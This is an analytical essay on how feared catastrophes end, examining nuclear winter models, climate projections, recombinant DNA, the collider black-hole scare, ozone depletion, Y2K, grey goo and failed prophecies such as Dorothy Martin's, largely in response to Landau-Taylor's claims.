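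The theory, as scientists have since developed it, depends on how high the smoke rises. In the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the troposphere, rain removes most particles within about a week. The stratosphere above it has almost no rain and little vertical mixing, so particles can stay there for years. A very hot fire can carry smoke to the top of the troposphere or beyond. Soot, also called black carbon, then absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which rises and carries the soot higher. Scientists call this self-lofting. The ground below receives less light and cools, rainfall declines, and crops fail even in countries that no bomb has hit.

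Sagan campaigned hard for the theory. According to Powell, he used a public relations firm and told the readers of *Parade* about nuclear winter more than a month before *Science* printed the paper, though other scientists had reviewed the work at an informal meeting in April. He warned that neither a shelter nor a flight to New Zealand would save anyone, and asked readers to write to the American and Soviet leaders. Landau-Taylor concludes that activist-scientists largely invented the models to frighten governments. The campaign is a good reason to check the work carefully, but the research on Martian dust in 1971 cannot have been meant to frighten Ronald Reagan, who took office ten years later.

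### The weak links

The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is the product of four quantities: the fuel in the target area, the share of it that burns, the soot each burned tonne gives off, and the share of that soot that rises above the rain. If each could be half or double the best estimate, the calculated amount could be sixteen times too high or too low. The number of bombs, the choice of targets and the effect of sudden cold on harvests add further uncertainty.

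How much burns after a nuclear explosion depends on the place. The fire at Nagasaki covered about a quarter of the area burned at Hiroshima, perhaps because hills shielded buildings from the flash, firebreaks stopped the flames, and there was less to burn. Modern cities contain different materials from the wooden Japanese cities of 1945. A blast can put out flames and bury fuel under rubble, but it can also leave rubble smouldering and start new fires. The National Academies found that researchers know less about the fuel in cities than in forests.

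Fresh soot repels water, but soot that has picked up a coating of other chemicals attracts it, and rain can then wash the soot out of the air. But water vapour releases heat as it condenses in a rising column of smoke, which can lift the smoke several kilometres higher. Nobody has measured how much soot rain removes after a nuclear attack.

Estimates of the cooling soon came down. In 1985 the US National Research Council assumed a slightly larger war than TTAPS had, but somewhat less smoke. It estimated that temperatures would fall by 10 to 20°C, still enough to destroy a summer's crops across much of the northern hemisphere.

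### Kuwait, Canada and Australia

The first large test came in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. In January Richard Turco, the lead author of the TTAPS paper, had said that a month of oil fires could send about three million tonnes of smoke high into the air and darken as much as 20% of the sky worldwide. He, Sagan and Crutzen expected serious effects in South Asia and perhaps across a significant part of the northern hemisphere, while others expected almost none. Zimmer (1992) reported in *Discover* magazine that everyone had been wrong in some way.

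Hobbs and Radke, in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, reported on flights through the smoke that spring, when about 4.6 million barrels of oil were burning each day. They found that the fires emitted about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, or roughly 100,000 tonnes a month. Soot is only part of smoke, but this is still far below Turco's three million tonnes. The smoke blocked most of the sunlight near the Gulf, but it did not rise high or stay in the air for long, and it probably had little effect on the global climate.

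This was a clear failure for the forecasters, who had chosen to apply their ideas to Kuwait. It is weaker evidence about burning cities, because hundreds of separate wells do not heat the air in the same way as one continuous fire several kilometres wide, which draws in wind from all sides and sends up a single column of smoke.

On 12 August 2017, wildfires in western Canada and the north-western United States created a storm cloud that carried smoke into the stratosphere. In *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere to form a persistent plume*, Yu, Toon and colleagues tracked the smoke by satellite and balloon. It rose from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, and satellites could detect it for more than eight. Its lifetime was about 150 days, while a standard climate model predicted about 250.

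Landau-Taylor cites this difference as evidence against nuclear winter. The smoke did disappear faster than the models predicted, but he leaves out the reason. About 98% of the smoke was organic particles, which sunlight and ozone slowly destroy, and the standard model had left out this chemistry. Soot is much more durable. Most studies of nuclear winter had ignored organic particles on the assumption that they vanish quickly, but Yu and colleagues found that they last longer.

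The fire also confirmed self-lofting, which scientists had predicted in the 1980s but never seen. It did so with only about 6,000 tonnes of soot, while nuclear war studies typically assume about 50,000 tonnes for each bomb dropped on a city. But those studies predict that soot-rich smoke will climb to 50 kilometres or more, which nobody has observed. Toon and Alan Robock, who both worked on the 2017 study, had spent decades modelling nuclear winter, but Toon conceded in *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019) that the cooling might be somewhat shorter than models had predicted.

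The Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 were larger, and some of their smoke climbed to 35 kilometres. The National Academies used them to estimate what share of a fire's smoke reaches the stratosphere. Of the roughly 7.5 million tonnes of particles the fires produced, about 1.1 million, or 15%, reached the stratosphere. Because both figures are very uncertain, the committee also ran a simulation over their likely ranges and got an average of 28%, with an error almost as large as the estimate. Large fires can evidently put a lot of smoke into the stratosphere, but these fires were a poor guide to how much a burning city would put there.

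### The dispute over burning cities

In 2007 Toon, Robock and colleagues revived the subject by modelling a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each exploded fifty bombs of about the size used on Hiroshima. They estimated the fuel in crowded city districts at 11 tonnes per person and assumed fires like Hiroshima's. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, simulated a similar war with a detailed model of how fire spreads, using fuel data from a generic American suburb.

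| Estimate | War | Smoke or soot | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | 5,000 megatons | 225 million tonnes of smoke | About 35°C inland, before allowing for the oceans |
| National Research Council, 1985 | 6,500 megatons | 180 million tonnes of smoke | 10 to 20°C |
| Toon and Robock, 2007 | 100 bombs, 1.5 megatons in all | 5 million tonnes of soot | 1.25°C, global average |
| Reisner, 2018 | A similar war | 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot above 12 km | Too small to distinguish from normal variation |

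The two recent groups differ by a factor of more than twenty on how much soot would reach the stratosphere, but they largely agree on what it would do to the climate. When Reisner's group put five million tonnes into the stratosphere of its own climate model, temperatures near the ground fell by as much as 2°C. The dispute is therefore mainly about the fires. Reisner's group modelled a suburb, which has less to burn than a crowded city centre, and this favoured a low soot estimate. Critics also object that the simulation left out the heat released by condensing water. Some of the alarming simulations, however, have assumed that the smoke is pure soot, which makes it rise faster and last longer than real smoke would.

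Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in keeping a nuclear first strike credible, and a strike that would ruin the attacker's own harvests is less credible. Many university scientists also hope that their findings will discourage nuclear war, so motives cannot settle the question. Researchers at Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories, reached results between the two positions. They found negligible effects when smoke rose only 2 to 4 kilometres, and increasingly large effects from hotter fires.

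The National Academies did not choose between the camps when they reported in June 2025. Their committee did no modelling and left out fallout. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates at every step and is especially large for fires and human behaviour. It asked government agencies to organise systematic comparisons between models. It also noted that many earlier studies had assumed far larger arsenals than exist today, and that countries at war would be more likely to use about half their weapons than all of them. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members said that only the larger wars were likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to have global effects, and that the outcome of smaller wars would depend on the circumstances.

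Most later studies still start with the disputed amount of soot. For example, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses simulations that begin with either 5 million or 150 million tonnes. Governments can learn from its results what would happen if that much soot rose, but not whether it would. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

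### Did the believers swap fallout for winter?

Landau-Taylor writes that the nuclear winter models "have not held up well to empirical verification". This criticism is fair for the Kuwait forecast and the most extreme temperatures predicted in 1983. It is wrong about self-lofting, which real fires have confirmed twice, and premature about the predictions for soot from cities, which no event has tested since 1945. A large nuclear war could plausibly cause global cooling and famine, though nobody can say how severe they would be. That it would end civilisation is a much stronger claim, and he is right that experts have no widely accepted case for it.

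Nuclear winter does fairly well on independence, because its physics came from research on planets, volcanoes and the extinction of the dinosaurs. However, Sagan's group took the idea about smoke from Crutzen and Birks, so the two groups' findings were not separate discoveries. Sagan added the new fear to the older fear of fallout, which in this report's terms is accumulation. His *Parade* article estimated that about 30% of the land at northern middle latitudes would receive more than 250 rads of fallout, when a dose of 400 would probably kill. That is a terrible regional danger, but far less than the death of all life that people had feared from the cobalt bomb.

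The predicted cooling shrank in the 1980s, and in 2007 the researchers did not describe the effects of a war between India and Pakistan as a nuclear winter. But Ross reports that they expected a war between the United States and Russia to cool the Earth by at least as much as the last ice age, even though both countries had dismantled most of their weapons. A sceptic could reasonably ask why the conclusion survived such a large cut in the arsenals. The best answer is that in newer models soot stays aloft for years, while TTAPS expected the thickest smoke to last a few weeks. The fires of 2017 and 2020 give some support to the newer models.

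The charge may fit the public better than the scientists, but polls give it little support. As Powell notes, Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when Sagan publicised nuclear winter, which did not revive them. People can also expect a nuclear war without expecting it to end civilisation. Landau-Taylor expects that a new model may replace nuclear winter within a decade or two. That would support his argument only if nobody had found the new model's mechanism independently.

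### From pollution to warming

*The Limits to Growth* helped to spread the fear that industrial waste would poison the Earth. That fear later weakened, which Landau-Taylor attributes to the air scrubbers, better incinerators and lined landfills that most wealthy countries made compulsory during the 1970s. In his account, people who still felt that industry must end in ruin then needed another reason, and found one in global warming in the late 1980s.

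The history of climate science does not fit this account. In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall began measuring how gases such as carbon dioxide absorb heat. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Charles Keeling started measuring that amount continuously in Hawaii in 1958 and soon showed that it was rising. All three began this work before the pollution scare of the 1970s, so none could have been looking for a replacement for it. Warming received more publicity in the late 1980s, above all after the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that it had begun.

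People also did not have to give up the older fear of industrial waste to worry about the climate, because carbon dioxide is itself a waste product of industry. It is much harder to remove than soot or sulphur because burning any fossil fuel produces it in enormous quantities. A society can therefore clean up its rivers while its carbon dioxide emissions continue to warm the climate.

### The measured warming and the uninhabitable planet

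The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, reported in 2021 that the world was about 1.1°C warmer in the 2010s than in the late nineteenth century, and that human activity had unequivocally warmed it. It also reported that the sea had risen by about 20 centimetres since 1901. The World Meteorological Organization put the warming at about 1.55°C for 2024, though a single year can be unusually hot. These measurements do not depend on whether forecasts of collapse are correct.

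Warming projections depend on what people do. In November 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and that governments could reduce this to between 2.3 and 2.5°C by keeping their pledges. Ten years earlier it had expected 3 to 3.5°C. The estimates have come down as policies and technology changed, as they should if forecasters are following the evidence. Warming of nearly 3°C would still bring far more dangerous heat, damage harvests in poor countries and drive many species to extinction. Landau-Taylor calls the effects of several degrees of warming "moderate problems", which is too mild.

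The claim that climate change would cause human extinction or make the planet uninhabitable reached a mass audience in the late 2010s. A British protest movement founded in 2018 called itself Extinction Rebellion. In 2021 the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change, and 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". The IPCC had not projected extinction or an uninhabitable planet.

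The failed predictions that Landau-Taylor mentions, such as coastal cities being under water by 2015, belong to this popular version. He does not say who made them. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC predicted that the sea would rise by about 20 centimetres by 2030. That was somewhat too high, but even if it had been right, no city would have been under water by 2015.

Scientists have not ruled out the worst outcomes of warming. Landau-Taylor accepts that some amount of warming would cause human extinction, though he doubts that 5°C would be enough. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had studied extreme outcomes too little to know how likely they are. They called for more research, and campaigners who cite the paper as a forecast repeat the mistake of the Parisians who treated Lalande's possible comet as an imminent one.

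By 2025 prominent people were describing the danger of climate change in very different ways. At the climate summit in Brazil that November, António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, warned that even a temporary rise above 1.5°C could expose billions of people to unlivable conditions. His warning was alarming, but it covered many places rather than the whole planet. A few weeks earlier Bill Gates, who had spent heavily on clean energy, wrote that climate change would have serious consequences, especially for the poor, but would not lead to humanity's demise. He wanted governments to pay more attention to health and farming in poor countries. Guterres and Gates disagreed far more about priorities than about climate science, and neither predicted human extinction.

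In April 2026 Landau-Taylor wrote that fear of a climate apocalypse seemed to have faded, and that few people were as emotionally invested in the idea as they had been even in 2021. He cites no polling. If he is right, the public has lost interest in the prophecy of doom while the warming it exaggerated has continued.

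## The different ways a feared catastrophe stops being feared

Fears of catastrophe have ended in five ways. Researchers may test a danger and find that it is small, or people may act to prevent it. The predicted date may pass without incident, or the conditions that made the danger likely may no longer exist. People may also stop paying attention to a danger that remains, as may be happening with the climate.

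### The evidence for each ending

Researchers can show that a danger was small only with a test that could have revealed a large one. Without such a test, they can say only that the danger has not appeared yet.

It is harder to show that precautions prevented a disaster. The best evidence is a comparison with a place or period in which people did not take them.

The end of a feared catastrophe is easiest to establish when the predicted date passes without it. But a missed date explains less than any other ending, because it shows only that the prediction was wrong, not whether the danger was imaginary, averted or merely late.

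If a fear faded because the conditions behind it ended, those conditions should have changed measurably before the fear declined. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor argues that fear of nuclear winter faded partly because of problems with the models, but mostly because of disarmament campaigns and the end of the Cold War, after which the media seldom raised the subject. The world's arsenals did shrink, from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But thousands of weapons remain, so part of the decline in fear was a loss of attention. Showing a loss of attention requires evidence that the danger held steady or grew while fewer people thought about it, as Boyer found for nuclear weapons after 1963.

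### Two fears that researchers could test

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace this moratorium with precautions. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories, and researchers would use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules in June 1976.

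Public alarm peaked after the scientists had begun to calm down. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months. Meanwhile, researchers were testing the danger directly. In one set of experiments, published in 1979, they put the DNA of a virus that readily infects mice into laboratory bacteria. Mice that were fed or injected with the live bacteria did not catch the virus.

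The government loosened its rules in stages from 1979, and by the early 1980s researchers could do most of this work with ordinary laboratory precautions. If the strict rules had been preventing an epidemic, accidents should have followed when they were relaxed, but none did. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

These results apply to accidents with weakened bacteria. They provide little evidence about the risk of someone deliberately making a dangerous germ, and specialists have continued to fear engineered pandemics. The 1974 letter's signatories said only that they did not know how large the risk was, which is far from predicting doom.

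Physicists faced a similar fear in 2008, when CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start its Large Hadron Collider. Critics suggested that its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, and in March two men asked a court in Hawaii to stop the project. CERN replied in a safety report that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at equal or higher energies for billions of years. It estimated that they had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's entire research programmes on Earth.

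A good objection to this argument is that whatever a cosmic ray creates is moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while a black hole made by two beams meeting head-on could be slow enough to stay. Physicists replied that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. Astronomers can see very old stars of both kinds, so cosmic rays have evidently not destroyed them.

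On 10 September 2008, the day that frightened people, the Large Hadron Collider circulated its beams but did not make them collide, so the day did not test whether collisions were dangerous. Anyone who stopped being afraid the next day was right that the machine was safe, but had no new evidence for it. A fault shut the machine down on 19 September, and high-energy collisions did not begin until March 2010, when far fewer people were watching.

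### The ozone layer

The destruction of the ozone layer is the best example of a prevented danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can then destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

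The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened it, and rich countries stopped almost all production by 1996.

The case that the Montreal Protocol prevented a catastrophe depends on evidence for each step, because we can't observe what would have happened if governments had done nothing. Measurements from aircraft flown into the ozone hole in 1987 showed that ozone was low where reactive chlorine was high. Chlorine from the gases the treaty restricts peaked in the lower atmosphere around 1993 and then declined, as it should have if the treaty was working. United Nations scientists expect the Antarctic hole to close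 around 2066.

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065, and sunlight in cities as far north as Washington could burn fair skin in about five minutes. The growth rate is an assumption, and industry might have changed course without a treaty. But the chemistry is well established, and even slower growth would have done great damage.

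Landau-Taylor includes the replacement of CFCs among the problems that "the normal operation of industry" solved. Industry did invent the substitutes, but manufacturers had little reason to give up a cheap and profitable product until governments restricted it. Ozone depletion was a real, serious and global danger, but few people expected it to end civilisation, and most of the public discussion was about skin cancer.

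### The year 2000 fault

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved scarce computer storage by writing years with two digits. When 1999 became 2000, a computer might read "00" as 1900 and get ages, expiry dates and payments wrong. People called this fault Y2K, or the millennium bug. By 1998 the fear had spread from accounting software to "embedded systems", the small chips inside lifts, factories and power stations, which might all fail at the same moment. The worry was widespread, but only a minority expected doom. Some people on the internet called it "The End of the World As We Know It", or TEOTWAWKI.

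Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars responding to the millennium bug. Scientific American put the worldwide cost at more than $250 billion, and The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* put it at about $300 billion. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites a journalist's estimate of $500 billion, of which the United States spent about $100 billion.

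Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The committee's examples include late Medicare payments, credit card customers billed twice and trouble with a spy satellite system. It concluded that the spending had been necessary, but John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the danger since 1998, thought most of it had been wasted. Twenty-five years later, he wrote in *Y2K* that everyone had claimed victory and hardly anyone had changed their mind since.

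They could all claim victory because each had expected the quiet. Little should have happened in America whether its engineers repaired a dangerous fault or the fault was never very dangerous. No matter how closely we study a country that prepared thoroughly, we can't tell from the result whether prevention worked or the alarm was false.

The two explanations imply different outcomes for places that did not prepare. If the repairs prevented a disaster, those places should have suffered one. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) uses Italy, eastern Europe and small businesses as the comparison group. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italian organisations repaired only their most critical systems. Much of eastern Europe did almost nothing. A British business group advised travellers to stay out of Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year.

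It matters that people who believed in the danger had predicted what would happen in these places. In September 1999 the Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. No serious ones occurred, though an Australian government report found a Slovenian weekly magazine with the wrong date on it.

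Defenders of the repairs reply, among other things, that other countries had fewer computers to fail. That may be true of the poorest countries, but as Quiggin points out, computers were widespread in Italy. He adds that countries still relying on old machines and programs should have had the worst trouble.

A stronger reply is that the unprepared countries benefited from everyone else's work. The Senate Special Committee found that multinational companies had fixed the systems in their foreign branches and pressed local suppliers to fix theirs, and that latecomers had used diagnostic tools developed in America. If so, Italy was partly protected, and the comparison makes the danger look smaller than it was. Quiggin answers that borrowed tools could not have been enough if, as the experts had insisted, engineers had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. He also asks why Australia did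 not copy Italy and save its money. That second point is weaker, because the tools would not have existed if every country had waited to borrow them.

The committee also found that many countries had set their computers' clocks back, or had staff ready to run systems by hand. These measures count as prevention, but they were far cheaper than rewriting the software.

Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, gave another explanation in the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, saying that many people overseas had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems. He had some evidence, since 32 countries had officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had reported some in many of them. But people who are embarrassed can hide a payroll error much more easily than a national blackout.

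The comparison therefore shows fairly clearly that civilisation was not close to collapse, because countries that made little effort kept their electricity, banks and telephones. It cannot show that all the repairs were useless, since a hospital or an airline that depended on correct dates might have been in real trouble without them.

Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had led international Y2K work at the consulting firm Deloitte, makes the best case for the repairs in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). He describes faults that companies found before the date arrived. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system refused to let anyone in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% of them used dates, and 4% of those had a fault, so only about three were faulty. Even three faults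 could matter, because Kraft would have had to stop a production line if it could not monitor the cooking.

Better testing drastically reduced the estimated danger from embedded systems. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts had expected 2 to 3% of chips to fail, according to the Senate Special Committee, but tests in the last months of 1999 implied a rate of 0.001%. Thomas cites a figure of about 7 billion embedded systems worldwide. Across all of them, the earlier rate would have meant 140 to 210 million failures and the later one about 70,000. This part of the Y2K fear ended because engineers tested the danger and found it small, but only weeks before the deadline, after most of the money had been spent.

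Quiggin thinks the general answer was available earlier. The Gartner Group, a consultancy that had done much to spread the alarm, estimated that about 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as organisations began to process dates in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed, so he argues that the best forecast was no critical failures in 2000 either. Repairs could explain part of this, but many poorly prepared organisations had also entered their 2000 financial year safely. In a survey of American firms before the new year, over 70% said they had already had Y2K faults, but the public had noticed almost none of them. For most of these firms, fixing each fault when it appeared would have been enough.

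Engineers prevented some Y2K failures, though probably not a catastrophe, but the public came to regard Y2K as a false alarm. Quiggin cites a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers in which 63% called it mostly hype. Neither the American nor the Australian government seriously compared the costs with the benefits, so nobody knows how much of the money was well spent.

### Grey goo

The engineer Eric Drexler described the danger of runaway nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If one of them took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of material first. Drexler called the result "gray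 goo".

The idea stayed mainly among specialists until April 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy warned about self-replicating machines in *Wired* magazine. Michael Crichton published a thriller about a swarm of them two years later. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix revised the original picture, arguing that a factory made of tiny machines would not need any part that could survive and multiply on its own. They also argued that a machine able to live off the natural world would be very hard to design, so nobody would make one by accident.

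This ending is hard to classify. Nobody had tested the danger, because nobody had built an assembler, and some chemists doubted that anyone could. It comes closest to a change in conditions. The accident had seemed likely only while engineers expected to build free-living replicators, and by 2004 Drexler, who had originated the idea, saw no reason to build them. He and Phoenix did not rule out that someone might build them deliberately as a weapon. Most people stopped thinking about that possibility too, although no one had shown it to be impossible.

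People who make a frightening idea famous rarely correct it in public. Drexler had an incentive to, because the fear was damaging the reputation of the technology he wanted to promote. But his argument doesn't depend on his motives, and engineers can check it.

### Do people wait twenty or thirty years?

Landau-Taylor claims in Palladium that people give an apocalypse "about twenty or thirty years to arrive". Testing this requires a start and an end date for each fear. The starting dates below are roughly when each fear reached a wide public or, for DNA, ozone and grey goo, when specialists first raised it. The end is harder to date. Where there are no polls, the table uses the event that seems to have settled the matter or Landau-Taylor's account of when the fear faded.

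| Fear | Start | End | Years | Main reason it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and the bomber | 1918 | 1945 | 27 | The war came and civilisation survived |
| Nuclear war in general | 1945 | Continuing | 80 or more | Attention has lapsed and returned |
| Fallout and the cobalt bomb | 1950 | 1963 | 13 | Tests moved underground |
| Overpopulation | 1968 | After 1999 | More than 31 | Harvests grew and the date passed |
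| Scarcity and pollution | 1972 | Late 1980s | About 15 | Rich countries cleaned up |
| Nuclear winter | 1983 | About 1991 | About 8 | The Cold War ended |
| An uninhabitably hot planet | 1988 | About 2024 | About 36 | Attention lapsed, if it has |
| Artificial intelligence | 2022 | Continuing | 4 so far | Undecided |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | About 1982 | 8 | Tests found the danger small |
| Ozone loss | 1974 | 1996 | 22 | Governments prevented it |
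| Year 2000 fault | 1998 | 2000 | 2 | The date passed |
| Grey goo | 1986 | 2004 | 18 | Engineers dropped the design |
| Collider | 2008 | 2010 | 2 | Collisions did no harm |

Only two of the thirteen fears lasted between twenty and thirty years. One, ozone loss, was hardly an apocalypse. The other, the fear of the bomber, ended because the expected war came, not because people grew tired of waiting. Landau-Taylor's claim is about popular apocalypses, and he could fairly object that the last five fears were never that. If we leave those out, along with AI, which is too recent to judge, seven older fears remain, and only the fear of the bomber lasted between twenty and thirty years.

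Many of these dates could move by several years. Mueller would date the fear of the bomber from around 1930, which shortens it to about fifteen years. Landau-Taylor says that the fear of global irradiation lasted "a decade or two", less than his own rule allows. Dating the climate fear from 2006, when Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, gives about eighteen years instead of 36, and dating it from Extinction Rebellion in 2018 gives six. Anyone who can choose the dates after seeing the result can make almost any fear appear to last about a generation.

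The table probably also overstates how long people feared complete collapse from nuclear war or overpopulation, because the polls on both subjects include people who expect a lesser disaster.

How long a fear lasts seems to depend more on whether a date or a test can settle it than on its age. Y2K had a fixed date, researchers could test recombinant DNA and the collider, and all three fears ended within eight years. Fears with neither a date nor a possible test, such as the fear of nuclear war, can last as long as the danger does. Thirteen cases are too few to prove this, but they give some reason to doubt that the public loses patience with a fear after a set number of years.

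### What believers do when nothing happens

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the best-known account of people whose predicted apocalypse did not happen. They studied a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that beings from space sent her messages. She predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

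No saucer came, and early that morning Martin received a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity now telephoned newspapers and tried to win converts. Festinger attributed this to "cognitive dissonance", the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who have given up jobs or friends for a prophecy find it painful to admit they were wrong, and persuading others to believe it makes it seem more likely to be true.

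Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues from Festinger's newly opened papers that this account is largely false. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's two main followers, had sent her prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers, and Martin said the space beings had told her to spread the news. On 18 December Riecken himself wrote in his notes that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". *When Prophecy Fails* also treated similar events differently. Members spent over an hour in early December explaining their beliefs to a man selling burial plots, which the book counted as part of a period of little recruiting. It used Martin's hour-and-a-half lecture to an air force sergeant on 18 December as an example of the group's new zeal.

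The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Martin had told Riecken that he was a favourite son of God, and members called him Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken pretended to doubt in order to draw out what became an emotional speech about keeping faith. Riecken then went back inside and said his doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened at once and began to write the message about the cancelled flood.

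The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a flying saucer magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up. She later attracted new followers under another name, and Kelly found no defence of the 1954 prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

Kelly's evidence of the early recruiting and the interference is strong, and it makes the book poor proof that failed prophecies create missionaries. The evidence that belief died is weaker. When Martin said she had never expected a real saucer, she may have been making the kind of excuse that Festinger's theory predicts. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that she and the Laugheads became more committed to their belief in visitors from space after the failure. Kelly answers that the book was about a particular prophecy. Festinger and his colleagues did not expect followers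 of a preacher who wrongly dated the return of Christ to give up Christianity, so a lasting interest in flying saucers does not count as faith in the flood. Gulyas also doubts that the flaws in one study weaken the theory of dissonance much, since it now rests on a great deal of other research.

Later studies mostly found that a failed prophecy hurts a movement. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group in the early 1960s saw no burst of recruiting after the apocalypse it predicted did not come, and a Baha'i sect studied in 1983 lost members and enthusiasm. Two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found that they won fewer converts after a missed date. Many scholars of religion nevertheless hold that groups usually survive. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2023) disputes this, mainly on the grounds that groups which collapse leave little behind for scholars to study. It reports that,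 of five groups listed as survivors in one influential review, two had fallen apart immediately and a third had lost much of its membership.

Y2K was a much larger failure of a dated prophecy, and no psychologist was influencing the believers. In the first days of January 2000, Scientific American reported that survivalist websites had record traffic, much of it from disillusioned visitors asking how they had been taken in. According to Quiggin, many of the people who had predicted the end of the world as we know it disappeared from public view. A handful suggested that the system had really collapsed and that someone was hiding the truth. The officials who had run the repair programmes kept their original opinion, with much better grounds than Martin had, since at least some of the faults they had fixed were real.

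Most people who fear a technology have sacrificed much less than Laughead, who lost his job, and they don't belong to a group that would notice if they changed their minds. So they can let the subject drop, as Landau-Taylor says most do. Authors and campaigners have a reputation to protect, and they often do what Martin did, abandoning the date but keeping the beliefs behind it. Ehrlich did this after the famines he predicted didn't come, though he had far better reasons than Martin for his wider concerns.

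## Whether one fear replaces another, and what is passed on

When the fears since 1918 are listed by date, each seems to replace the one before it. At least three different processes could have produced that list.

Displacement means that a new danger draws attention away from an old one. If this explains the sequence, attention to the old danger should fall when the new one becomes prominent, not several years earlier. Accumulation means that new fears are added to old ones that persist. In that case, polls should show the old fears near their former level, and people who fear the newest technology should often fear the older ones too. Inheritance means that people, organisations, images or remedies pass from one feared technology to the next. It has no implications for how many people are afraid, but there should be evidence of it in biographies and in the methods of campaigns.

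All three can happen at once. Because newspapers have limited space, a new fear could push an old one off the front page without anyone ceasing to believe in the old one.

### Competition for limited space

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk gave an influential explanation of how one social problem displaces another. People argue about social problems in what they call public arenas, such as newspapers, parliaments and courts. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity", because editors can print only so many stories and committees can hold only so many hearings. Unless that capacity grows, a new problem can usually enter only if another leaves.

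The seriousness of a problem does not by itself determine whether it gets public attention. Its promoters also have to keep it dramatic. Attention in one place helps a problem get attention elsewhere. For example, a newspaper story may prompt a parliamentary hearing, which then makes more news. As a result, a few problems become very well known, while most get hardly any attention.

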